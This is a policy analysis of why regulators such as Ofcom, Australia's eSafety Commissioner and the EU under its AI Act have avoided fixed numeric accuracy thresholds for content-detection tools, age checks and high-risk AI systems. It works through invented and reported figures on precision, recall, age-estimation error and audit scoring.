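Ofcom's remaining reason was that there was no agreement on an acceptable level of performance. Many of the tools had never been tested in comparable ways. The minister could set the threshold so high that no tool would pass and Ofcom could not use its power, or so low that poor tools would pass. The 15 imaginary tools in Ofcom's consultation illustrate the first danger, since none would meet its example threshold of 95 percent precision and 75 percent recall. Only one has a precision above 95 percent,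 and it finds just 44 percent of the illegal items.

This is a reason to postpone choosing a number. Comparable tests could show what the tools can do, but Ofcom later decided not to require such tests. The argument also assumes that a threshold should reflect what tools can currently do. Someone who shared the worry some workshop participants raised could reply that a threshold should reflect what society is willing to accept. On that view, if no tool passed, none would yet be good enough to impose on people's messages. Ofcom acknowledged in 2026 that suitable technology "may not currently exist".

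### How the benchmarked thresholds would have worked

Under Ofcom's 2024 proposal, Ofcom or a contractor would have tested all the tools in a category on the same data, and the minister would have approved only the formula for the pass marks. Ofcom consulted on two formulas:

- Under the first, a tool's score had to reach the 75th percentile of all the tools tested, which is roughly the top quarter.
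- Under the second, a tool's score could be no more than 10 percent worse than the best tool's. Ofcom called this the "90th percentile of the top-performing technology", although it is not a percentile in the usual sense.

Under either formula, a tool had to reach the threshold for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and for at least one other measure, such as speed. Ofcom considered it unfair to require high scores on every measure, because improving one can lower another.

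Ofcom illustrated the formulas with invented scores for seven tools.

| Tool | F1 score | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Passes top-quarter rule | Passes 10 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 58.67 | 44% | 88% | 25% | No | No |
| Beta | 61.75 | 90% | 47% | 7% | No | No |
| Gamma | 56.28 | 53% | 60% | 18% | No | No |
| Delta | 75.23 | 71% | 80% | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| Epsilon | 73.66 | 59% | 98% | 20% | No | Yes |
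| Zeta | 62.78 | 77% | 53% | 13% | No | No |
| Eta | 75.13 | 89% | 65% | 7% | Yes | Yes |

The F1 threshold is 74.39 under the top-quarter rule and 67.71 under the 10 percent rule. Delta has the best F1 score and passes because it is fast, although it misses the thresholds for precision, recall and the false positive rate under both rules. Epsilon passes the 10 percent rule even though it flags a fifth of harmless items. On a service carrying a billion messages a day, nearly all of them lawful, that would mean about 200 million daily false alarms.

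The scores are made up, but they show that a benchmarked threshold can identify the best tools available without guaranteeing that any of them is good enough. Under the top-quarter rule, about a quarter of the tools reach the F1 threshold whether the whole group is excellent or poor. A developer might lower the threshold by entering several mediocre products, provided they passed the audit.

Requiring a second measure can also produce strange results. In a second round, Ofcom applied the thresholds from the first to eight more invented tools. Kappa has the highest F1 score of the eight, but it fails the 10 percent rule because its recall of 87 percent is just below the 88.2 percent threshold and it misses every other threshold. Lambda finds only 62 percent of illegal items but passes because it is fast. Ofcom accepted that either formula might sometimes admit a weak tool or narrowly exclude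 a strong one.

Benchmarking had advantages. Some tools would probably always pass, so Ofcom could use its power, and the thresholds could rise with the technology without new approval from the minister. Ofcom planned to update the thresholds every four years, but would keep them for eight years if no more tools came forward after the first round. The first applicants would have had to apply without knowing the thresholds, because their own results would determine them.

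### Why Ofcom dropped independent testing

Benchmarked thresholds require someone other than the developer to run the tests. In the Ofcom feasibility study, PUBLIC estimated how much this testing would add to the scheme's cost.

| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year of accreditation | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

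The ranges are wide because the cost depends on how Ofcom runs the scheme and how complex the testing is. PUBLIC based its findings on 24 interviews, seven survey responses and published documents, so the figures are rough. Much of the extra money would pay for test data and a secure place to use it. Only a limited number of organisations can legally handle CSEA material, and the people PUBLIC consulted preferred to keep it on the tester's premises instead of in the cloud.

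Ofcom said it left independent testing out of its final advice because testing would raise costs for both the regulator and developers, and because the added expense and complexity might discourage developers from applying. Ofcom had also warned in 2024 that developers might be reluctant to submit commercially sensitive products for testing.

The risk of discouraging developers is the better reason, because the scheme is voluntary and Ofcom can't impose a tool that nobody submits. The cost seems less decisive. At the top of PUBLIC's ranges, testing adds £7.5 million in the first year. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period, so this is about £94,000 to £188,000 each. A small company would struggle to pay that, but it is a modest public expense for checking tools that could scan the private messages of everyone on a large service.

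The scheme relies on results that developers report about their own products. In its 2024 consultation, Ofcom cited research on how such results can be cherry-picked, misreported or contaminated by training data, and concluded that self-certification was unlikely to be reliable. The audit reduces this risk because an independent assessor examines how the developer ran its tests, although the assessor does not test the tool itself.

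Ofcom may still arrange tests before it issues a notice. It would probably learn more from these than from a general test, because they would involve the service that has to use the tool. But Ofcom has promised only to consider whether they are appropriate.

### How the audit is scored

Under Ofcom's draft standards, the audit covers four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each has several objectives, 16 in all. One concerns the quality of the developer's datasets, for example, and another its defences against people who try to fool the tool. The developer answers a set of questions on each objective, and an assessor grades every answer:

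- 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence
- 1 point for evidence with notable limitations
- 0 points if the required evidence is missing or appears misleading or inaccurate

An objective's score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available. A principle's score is the same percentage across all the questions under it. The overall score weights technical performance, fairness and robustness at 30 percent each, and maintainability at 10 percent.

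A tool needs at least 80 out of 100 on the "performance metrics" objective and at least 40 on every other objective. It also needs at least 60 on each principle and overall. The overall minimum has no practical effect, because a tool that scores at least 60 on every principle can't have a weighted average below 60.

The gap between 5 points and 1 matters a great deal. Suppose the performance metrics objective has five questions.

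| Grades | Score | Result on performance metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 80 | Pass |
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 68 | Fail |
| 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | Fail, though 40 is enough for any other objective |

A developer can pass with four excellent answers and the fifth left blank, but fails with three excellent answers and two limited ones. On the arithmetic alone, four excellent answers and a misleading fifth would also pass.

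The number of questions also affects how strict the pass mark is. With three questions, a developer needs full marks to reach 80. With four, it can have one limited answer but no missing ones. The minister approves the pass marks, but Ofcom writes the questions, which are not part of the standards. Ofcom could therefore make the test harder or easier without changing the approved pass mark.

These scores depend on the evidence a developer provides, and none of them measures how often the tool is right. A tool that finds 98 percent of illegal images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000 would score 68 and fail if its developer gave limited evidence on two of the five questions. A tool that finds 60 percent and wrongly flags one harmless image in 20 could score 100 if its developer documented everything thoroughly.

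The assessor does have some room to reject the second tool. Under the draft, the developer's results must show that the tool "is able to detect" the relevant content, and the developer must have used those results to judge whether the tool is suitable for its intended setting. The draft does not define how poor a result must be for the tool to fail this test. An assessor might decide that wrongly flagging one harmless image in 20 is too high an error rate. Assessors could apply their own numeric thresholds, which developers would not know in advance and which might differ between assessors.

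The draft is stricter than Ofcom's 2024 proposal, which set pass marks of 50 for each principle and 60 overall, with none for individual objectives. Under that proposal, a developer could have scored zero on performance metrics and still passed the technical performance principle with full marks on two of the other three objectives. The new mark of 80 prevents this. Ofcom also made the false positive rate a compulsory part of the evidence, partly in response to concerns about tools that misread context.

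The draft makes an exception for developers who built a tool without access to its data. If Ofcom accepts that they cannot provide certain evidence, it leaves the questions that need that evidence out of the calculation. The exception covers two of the three fairness objectives, on bias and on data processing. If Ofcom excluded both, the fairness score would depend only on whether Ofcom and the companies likely to use the tool can understand how it reaches its decisions. A tool could then pass on fairness without any evidence that it treats different groups equally well.

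An audit can still reveal problems that a single test score would not show, such as unrepresentative test data or a decline in performance over time. It can also cover tools as different as a hash matcher and a text classifier. But relying on audits means assuming that developers with good evidence and careful procedures tend to have accurate tools. That is plausible, but only testing the tools could confirm it.

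### The EU's approach to child abuse detection

The EU also wrote rules on detecting child abuse material without setting a required error rate. A temporary 2021 regulation created an exception to EU privacy law that let messaging and email companies scan for this material voluntarily. It required the technology to be "sufficiently reliable", meaning that it limited errors as far as possible, and required companies to report their false positives. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent regulation used almost the same reliability test for scanning that authorities could order.

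A duty to limit errors as far as possible can be stricter than a fixed number, because a company can't stop improving once it reaches 95 percent. It is also harder to enforce, since a regulator has to show that a lower error rate was possible. A report on false positives doesn't measure recall, so a company could improve its reported figures by raising the cut-off and missing more abuse.

The debate over the proposed regulation also came up in the UK consultation. One respondent cited a report in which the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, described reliable detection in encrypted messages as technically impossible without sacrificing privacy. X argued that scanning for specific content would compromise end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. An accuracy threshold would not settle that dispute, because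 even a perfectly accurate tool would need to examine the messages. Ofcom declined to exclude tools that scan encrypted messages from accreditation and said it would consider the effects on privacy before issuing a notice.

Google asked Ofcom to align its assessment with the indicators of accuracy and possible error rate that online platforms must already publish for their automated moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom agreed that developers could submit these figures as evidence in the UK audit.

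## Age checks in the UK and Australia

Ofcom declined to set a numeric accuracy threshold for age checks in January 2025, sixteen months before it gave its final advice on tools that detect illegal content. Under the Online Safety Act, websites that publish pornography must use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Services that allow users to share pornography or posts promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must also use them.

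A numeric accuracy threshold should be at least as practical for age checks as for anything else in online safety. One of the main difficulties with illegal-content tools is that people disagree about what counts as terrorism, for example. A date of birth is a matter of fact, and a tester can recruit children and adults whose documents prove their ages.

### How software estimates age from a face

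Ofcom studied 32 pornography, social media and dating services for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) and found that more of them offered facial age estimation than any other method. The user takes a selfie or a short video, and an AI model estimates their age (KGI, *Age Assurance Briefing Slides*, 2026). The model is not meant to identify the user. Developers train it on photographs of people whose ages they know, and it learns which facial features tend to go with which ages.

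The model produces an age in years, so testers usually report its mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true ages. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a mean error of 3.08 years from tests by NIST, the US government's standards institute.

Even if a model estimates teenagers' ages as accurately as anyone else's, it makes more wrong decisions about people close to the legal age, because a small error can put them on the wrong side of the limit. A 45-year-old passes an over-18 check whether the model estimates 42 or 48, but a one-year overestimate is enough to let a 17-year-old through. Teenagers just below the limit may also be the most motivated to get past the check.

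NIST's figure allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on the true age. Their standard deviation is then the mean absolute error multiplied by √(π/2), which comes to about 3.86 years. The chance that a person of true age a receives an estimate of at least c is:

chance of passing = Φ((a − c) / 3.86)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table applies the formula to people who are exactly the age listed.

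| True age | Passes if the cut-off is 18 | Passes if the cut-off is 23 | Passes if the cut-off is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 22% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 6% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 50% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 70% | 22% | 10% |
| 25 | 97% | 70% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 97% | 90% |

With a cut-off of 18, the tool would let in two in five 17-year-olds and turn away three in ten 20-year-olds.

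### Buffer ages

The usual remedy is a buffer, which Ofcom calls a "challenge age". Users pass a facial age check only if they look well over 18, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. Some shops do the same when selling alcohol, asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age.

In the table, raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 reduces the share of 17-year-olds who pass from 40 percent to 1.9 percent. It also reduces the share of 20-year-olds who pass from 70 percent to 10 percent, so about 90 percent of them need a second check. Those who have no suitable document, or give up, are wrongly refused.

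Good commercial tools may do much better than the table suggests. Yoti, which sells facial age estimation, told Ofcom that a cut-off of 23 would admit fewer than 0.5 percent of people aged 15 to 17, and a cut-off of 25 fewer than 0.2 percent. On the assumptions above, a tool with a mean error of about 1.9 years would admit 0.5 percent of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 23. Yoti has a commercial interest in its figures, but a model could plausibly estimate teenagers' ages more accurately than its average error across all ages suggests.

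An average can also hide differences between groups. According to *Age assurance and children's access*, Ofcom's statement explaining its January 2025 decision, accuracy varies with image quality, sex, skin tone and expression. Suppose the model in the table overestimates the ages of one group by two years. At a cut-off of 25, a 17-year-old in that group would have a 6 percent chance of passing, about three times the usual rate. Twelve App, which runs the social networking app Yubo, told Ofcom that such differences make it hard to choose the right buffer.

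The buffer also makes the whole process depend on the second check. iProov, which sells identity checks, warned that adding a second check gives a determined user another weakness to exploit. If 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds pass the face scan and 5 percent of the rest succeed with a borrowed document, about 6.8 percent get in, most of whom would not be counted in a test of the face scan alone.

Ofcom recommends a buffer for any service that uses age estimation, but has not said how large it should be. The Children's Commissioner for England wanted a cut-off of 25 or 30. Another respondent objected that a cut-off of 33 would inconvenience many adults, and said that tools that reject many legitimate users encourage people to bypass them. Ofcom decided that less accurate tools should have higher cut-offs. This is sensible, but a service cannot calculate the cut-off it needs without a maximum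 error rate.

### What "highly effective" means

Ofcom's guidance sets four criteria:

- Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in laboratory tests.
- Robustness is how well it works in unexpected or real-world conditions, such as poor lighting or a child holding up a picture of an adult.
- Reliability is whether its results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness is how far it avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes.

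A service has to meet all four criteria, though it may trade some performance on one for better performance on another. Ofcom lists seven methods that can be highly effective if a service uses them properly: facial age estimation, matching a selfie to photo ID, digital identity services, open banking, credit card checks, mobile network checks, and estimates based on where someone has used their email address. Asking users to state their own age does not qualify.

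Under Ofcom's draft guidance, a pornography site could meet the accuracy criterion by testing its method against suitable measures, whatever the result. The final version also requires the results to show that the method can correctly determine whether a user is a child. It does not specify how often the method must be right, so a company and Ofcom could disagree about whether the same test result is good enough.

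### The dispute over a percentage

Many companies wanted a numeric threshold for certainty, according to *The Safety Net* (2026) by the law firm Bristows. Charities and campaigners feared that without one, companies would choose the weakest check they could defend. Some argued that Parliament had expected Ofcom to set a standard of proof close to "beyond reasonable doubt".

The respondents proposed different figures:

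| Respondent | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| NSPCC, a children's charity | Correctly identify 95% of under-18s |
| Age Verification Providers Association | Stop more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s |
| Baroness Benjamin, a member of the House of Lords | 95% compliance for ages 16 to 18 and 99% for under-16s |
| Age Check Certification Scheme, a testing company | 99% "classification accuracy" |
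| Barnardo's, a children's charity | 99.91% true positive rate |

If the testing company's figure counts adults and children together, a site with fewer than one child per 100 visitors could reach it by admitting everyone. The other proposals set no limit on how many adults a site may turn away.

Small differences in a rule's wording can also determine whether a model passes. Suppose a tester recruits equal numbers of children of every age from 8 to 17 and tests the model from the earlier table at a cut-off of 22. The model stops 97.7 percent of all the children and 99.1 percent of those under 16, which meets the trade body's proposal. But it admits about one in ten 17-year-olds, and it would fail Baroness Benjamin's version, which counts older teenagers separately, because it stops only 92 percent of those aged 16 and 17. Younger children are easy to recognise, so a tester can raise the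 overall score by recruiting more of them.

Ofcom said that a single figure could not cover all four criteria and that a method's performance changes when a service combines it with other technologies. It also found too little independent evidence, no consistent way to test methods, and no performance standards agreed by the industry. The same tool could get different scores depending on the test images. Ofcom expected rapid improvement over the following 12 to 18 months and worried that an early threshold would exclude promising methods.

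The Age Check Certification Scheme disagreed with Ofcom about the evidence, citing its own 2023 research on measuring age checks, which Ofcom and the ICO had commissioned. Ofcom thought the same research showed that the problem was complex and needed more work. The certifier knew the tests well, but it stood to gain from a rule requiring them.

Ofcom's argument about inconsistent tests is strong for all seven methods together, because no single test covers both a face scan that misjudges someone's age and a child who borrows a parent's credit card. The argument is weaker for facial age estimation alone, because NIST already tests competing products. Ofcom could have tied a threshold for that method to a fixed set of test images and required separate results for 16- and 17-year-olds.

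The test also would not have to be very large. By the rule of three, a test on 299 children with no errors would support a claim of 99 percent recall, and even Barnardo's figure would require only about 3,300 children. Match Group, which owns dating apps, told Ofcom that most services have no suitable sample of underage people from around the world. An independent laboratory could assemble one more easily than each service, although separate results for each age and ethnic group would require many more children.

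The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, suggested a compromise in which Ofcom would set a figure for each criterion. If a service fell below any of them, Ofcom could use the service's written records to decide whether it had made its best efforts. Missing a figure would lead to an investigation but wouldn't decide its outcome, which would address much of Ofcom's concern about reducing four criteria to one score.

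Ofcom accepted that benchmarks for technical accuracy might one day supplement the four criteria. It also acknowledged that it had confused measures with thresholds in its earlier consultation. It had already suggested measures that services could use, including the true positive and false positive rates, but it declined to set a minimum score.

### Technical standards

Two international standards might have supplied that minimum. IEEE 2089.1, from an engineers' professional body, covers online age verification, and ISO/IEC 27566 sets out a common framework for age assurance systems. Some members of the trade body techUK told Ofcom that both standards would give percentage levels to indicate performance, and that companies might struggle to comply without such figures.

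Ofcom did not make either standard mandatory. By January 2025, standards bodies had published early versions of some standards, but the first part of ISO/IEC 27566 was still in preparation. Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, a testing company, said standards for age estimation were less developed than those for photo ID and digital identity. Ofcom said it would check whether the finished standards matched its criteria, and would update its guidance if following them would help companies show they complied.

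Even if a standard sets percentage levels, a regulator still has to decide which level the law should require. A site selling kitchen knives and a site hosting pornography might need different levels. A certificate also describes the product as the laboratory tested it, but a service may use that product with a lower cut-off or a weaker second check. Ofcom treats certification under the UK government's digital identity framework as useful evidence of compliance, but not as proof.

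### Checks at 16

The UK government plans to ban under-16s from certain social media services, with the restrictions expected in spring 2027. Ofcom responded to Kendall's request on 29 October 2026 with its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm TLT, *Determining User Age* (2026), the assessment used the same four criteria as for checks at 18 and identified photo ID matching, digital identity services, banking-based checks and facial age estimation as suitable methods. Neither this summary nor another law firm's account, Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom To Issue Guidance On How Age Checks At 16 Can Support* (2026), mentions an accuracy threshold.

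A buffer is harder to use at 16 because many of the people it sends to a second check have no documents. In Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds*, Yoti's policy chief suggests a cut-off of 17 or 17.5, which she says almost all UK adults would pass easily. With the mean error of 3.08 years reported by NIST, a cut-off of 17.5 would admit about 26 percent of 15-year-olds. Reducing that share to 5 percent would require a mean error of about 1.2 years. Even then, about 84 percent of people who had just turned 16 would fail the face scan and need other proof of age.

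Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods* notes that this proof will often be photo ID. About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to Biometric Update, though some could obtain another kind of ID card. A rule requiring 99 percent recall at 16 would force services to use a larger buffer and send more of these teenagers to a check they may be unable to complete. Kendall had asked Ofcom to avoid excluding them.

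### Australia's duty to take reasonable steps

Since December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Because the duty is to take reasonable steps, a 15-year-old having an account does not by itself prove a breach. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, issued guidance in September 2025 that lets companies choose their methods and sets no minimum accuracy. Companies cannot rely only on the age that users enter.

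Before the law took effect, the Australian government commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme, the company that had urged Ofcom to require 99 percent, to run a trial of age-checking products. The testers examined more than 60 products from 48 suppliers, reviewed the suppliers' claims and tried some products with schoolchildren. They concluded in 2025 that private and effective age checks were possible, but that no one product would suit every service. They also found that facial estimates were less dependable close to the age limit, as expected from the table above. The trial did not set a pass mark for the law.

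It could show what the products were capable of, but not whether companies would use them. Early evidence from eSafety indicated that most children who still had accounts had never been asked for an age check, according to Biometric Update. AVPA, the age-check industry's trade body, has publicised research in the medical journal BMJ with a similar message, in a headline on its page *United Kingdom what does the law require*. AVPA's members would profit from more checks, but the regulator's finding supports the same conclusion.

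When a company checks only some users, the share of children it stops is:

share stopped = share checked × recall

If a platform checks 40 percent of its underage users, a tool with 95 percent recall stops 38 percent of all its underage users. Raising recall to 99 percent increases that share to 39.6 percent, while checking twice as many underage users with the original tool increases it to 76 percent. An accuracy threshold for the tool would therefore have done little about the main failure in Australia, but requiring platforms to check a minimum share of users might have helped a good deal.

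### What enforcement has turned on

The 32 UK services that Ofcom studied completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On average, 57.8 percent of users who completed a check passed it. That pass rate is little help in judging accuracy, because nobody knows how many of those users were adults.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, according to its press release *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*. Many of the failures it described were obvious, and a regulator does not need an accuracy percentage to decide that a missing check is not highly effective. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks, and sites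 without checks made up 33 percent of first-page results on Google and 54 percent on Bing in Ofcom's searches.

Ofcom found that some services' age checks lacked basic safeguards such as a buffer or liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. After Ofcom fined the adult-site operator AVS £1 million, the law firm Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* advised companies that their checks must not be easy to circumvent. Children have reportedly entered false birth dates and drawn on facial hair to fool face scans, according to Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement*. A tool that scored 99 percent in a laboratory could still accept a photograph of an adult if the service had switched off liveness detection.

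Other failures are harder to judge. More than one in ten people aged 15 to 17 were still using three major dating apps in December 2025 despite the apps' age checks, according to Verifymy, a company that sells such checks. The checks' miss rate can't be calculated from this figure, because it leaves out teenagers who tried to join and failed, and may include some who opened their accounts before the checks began. To enforce a recall threshold on live services, Ofcom would need either that missing information or test users of known ages.

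The lack of a numeric threshold is most likely to matter in disputes over age inference, where a platform estimates users' ages from their behaviour. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and found that their performance varied. It has opened an investigation into TikTok and expects platforms to support their claims with robust evidence, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom Warns That Tougher Action Is Needed On Age Assurance*. Without a threshold, a platform can argue that a system which finds most children is highly effective, and Ofcom has to explain why it is not. A minimum recall, meaning the share of children a system must find, would narrow the dispute to how the platform measured it. Recall would still be difficult to measure, because the platform may know only the ages its users claimed.

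For the planned ban for under-16s, Ofcom avoided the argument about accuracy by looking at when the check happens. Age inference has to observe people using a service before it can estimate their ages, so it cannot keep them out in the first place, however accurate it becomes. In June 2026 Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, also told the government that clarity had made compliance and enforcement easier, and asked for regulations that were as specific as possible, for example about which services the restrictions would cover (Griffiths, 2026, *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*).

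## The EU AI Act's requirement of an appropriate level of accuracy

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires accuracy without giving a figure. It covers far more kinds of software than the UK's rules on content detectors and age checks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, "high-risk" AI systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

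An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Many medical devices fall into this group.

### The duties around Article 15

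The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly than statisticians do. As Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the Commission takes it to mean a system's ability to perform the task its developer designed it for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, can therefore measure "accuracy" by recall, the false positive rate or any other metric that suits the task.

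The appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", according to the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*. These criteria can conflict. If the best cancer detectors on the market miss a fifth of cancers, a new one with the same miss rate matches the state of the art but may still be unfit for telling patients they are healthy.

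Several other articles add to the duty:

| Part of the Act | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article 9 | The provider manages the system's risks and tests it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand |
| Article 10 | The provider uses test data that suits the system's purpose |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider records its metrics, justifies them, and states the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people |
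| Articles 13 and 15 | The provider declares the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
| Article 26 | The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, follows the instructions and monitors performance |

The Act therefore does require numeric thresholds, but each provider chooses its own.

The duty to declare accuracy gives a hospital or employer a figure that it can check against its own experience. The figure is less useful for choosing between products, because two providers can report different measures from different tests. The instructions that contain it go to the deployer, so a patient or job applicant may never see them.

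Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could make the declared accuracy figures comparable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment's two reasons for the delay are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The duties will begin on the new dates even if the standards are still missing. A system already on the market by then generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, so some products could avoid Article 15 for years.

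### The standards meant to supply the detail

Since the 1980s, EU product laws have set out general aims, called essential requirements, and left the technical detail to standards. For AI, the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the matching legal requirement. This is called a "presumption of conformity". Providers may show compliance in other ways, and remain responsible for meeting the law itself.

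This approach works well for lifts, where engineers can broadly agree on how strong a cable must be. They have no comparable agreement on how many errors an AI system may make.

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy among the subjects of the standards. The work ran late, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed it up, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

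By February 2026, their AI committee had a joint draft on accuracy and robustness and planned to send it to the Commission before a public consultation, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, a trade union confederation. The committee then reorganised the series. A July list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, has parts on logging, transparency and human oversight but none on accuracy. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of Germany's standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of a separate part on accuracy and lists no draft. By contrast, the human oversight draft was open for public comment until 7 October, DIN reports.

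No draft of the accuracy standard is public, so outsiders cannot check whether it will contain a minimum value. Its scope, published on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and mentions no minimum. The standard is meant for every sector, so it is unlikely to set a single minimum.

Narrower standards also focus on method. According to ETUC, one on language processing explains how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations. Another will cover evaluation methods for computer vision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to describe procedures and leave the difficult judgements to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. They note that existing international software testing standards do much the same.

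The accuracy standard may also be late. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first AI Act standard that the Commission cited in the Official Journal concerns quality management. Its public consultation closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, and the Commission cited it by the end of November, about ten months later. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to finish consultation by about February 2027 to be cited before the first duties begin.

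### Four choices in testing a melanoma detector

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices in deciding whether a system is accurate enough: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what result to accept. They illustrate these choices with software that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles. Such software would probably be high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device.

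The figures below are invented. A provider tests two versions of a melanoma detector on the same 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

| | Cautious version | Selective version |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma patients found (of 100) | 95 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged (of 9,900) | 990 | 198 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
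| Precision | 8.8% | 28.8% |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 97.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 89% |

The selective version has higher accuracy and the cautious version has higher balanced accuracy, so the choice of measure can determine which one reaches patients. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless referral to a specialist as equal errors, although the missed cancer may be fatal.

The provider could correct this by counting each missed cancer as U errors and each needless referral as one. The cautious version misses 15 fewer cancers but refers 792 more healthy people, so it has the better score only if:

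U > 792 ÷ 15 ≈ 53

A provider that prefers the cautious version accepts up to 53 needless referrals to catch one more melanoma. Test results cannot show whether that trade-off is right. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using any value of U is an ethical position, because some people deny that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

Their paper opens with a real skin cancer app that claims "99.8% accuracy". The news headline they cite refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which suggests that the figure may be the share of cleared users who had no cancer. If one user in 500 had melanoma, an app that cleared everybody would also score 99.8 percent on that measure. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk app would have to state which measure its figure uses.

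Next, the provider has to balance recall against precision. Many developers combine the two in an F-score, which has a setting, β, for how much more recall should count:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1, this is the ordinary F1 score, and the selective version scores 0.42 to the cautious version's 0.16. A provider that considers recall twice as important as precision might set β to 2. The selective version still scores higher, 0.59 to 0.32, even though it misses four times as many cancers. The cautious version scores higher only when β exceeds about 6.3.

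An auditor who saw only the final F-score would struggle to tell what the provider had prioritised. A weighted average of recall and precision would be easier to interpret, and reporting them separately would be clearer still, though the provider would then have to judge what minimum to set for each measure. Annex IV calls for separate results for relevant groups of people but does not explicitly require separate results for each measure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning may apply to both kinds of breakdown.

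Choosing the test data also requires judgement, because melanoma can look different in different populations. Suppose 90 of the 100 melanoma patients have light skin and ten have dark skin, and the cautious version finds 89 of the 90 and six of the ten. Its overall recall is still 95 percent, but its recall for dark-skinned patients is 60 percent. With only ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate runs from 26 to 88 percent. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 370 dark-skinned melanoma patients.

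Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the training and test data. This becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Two sexes, three age bands and three skin tones make 18 combinations, with an average of only five or six of the 100 melanoma patients in each. The provider has to decide which groups are important enough to recruit more patients for, and may not notice poor results for the others.

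If the data include several photographs of each patient, the provider also has to decide whether to divide them into training and test sets by photograph or by patient. Dividing by patient better shows how the tool will perform on new people, since nobody it was trained on appears in the test, but it makes the sets harder to balance. Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, repeatedly draws new test sets from the existing data and measures how much the score varies, but it cannot correct for patients who are missing from the data.

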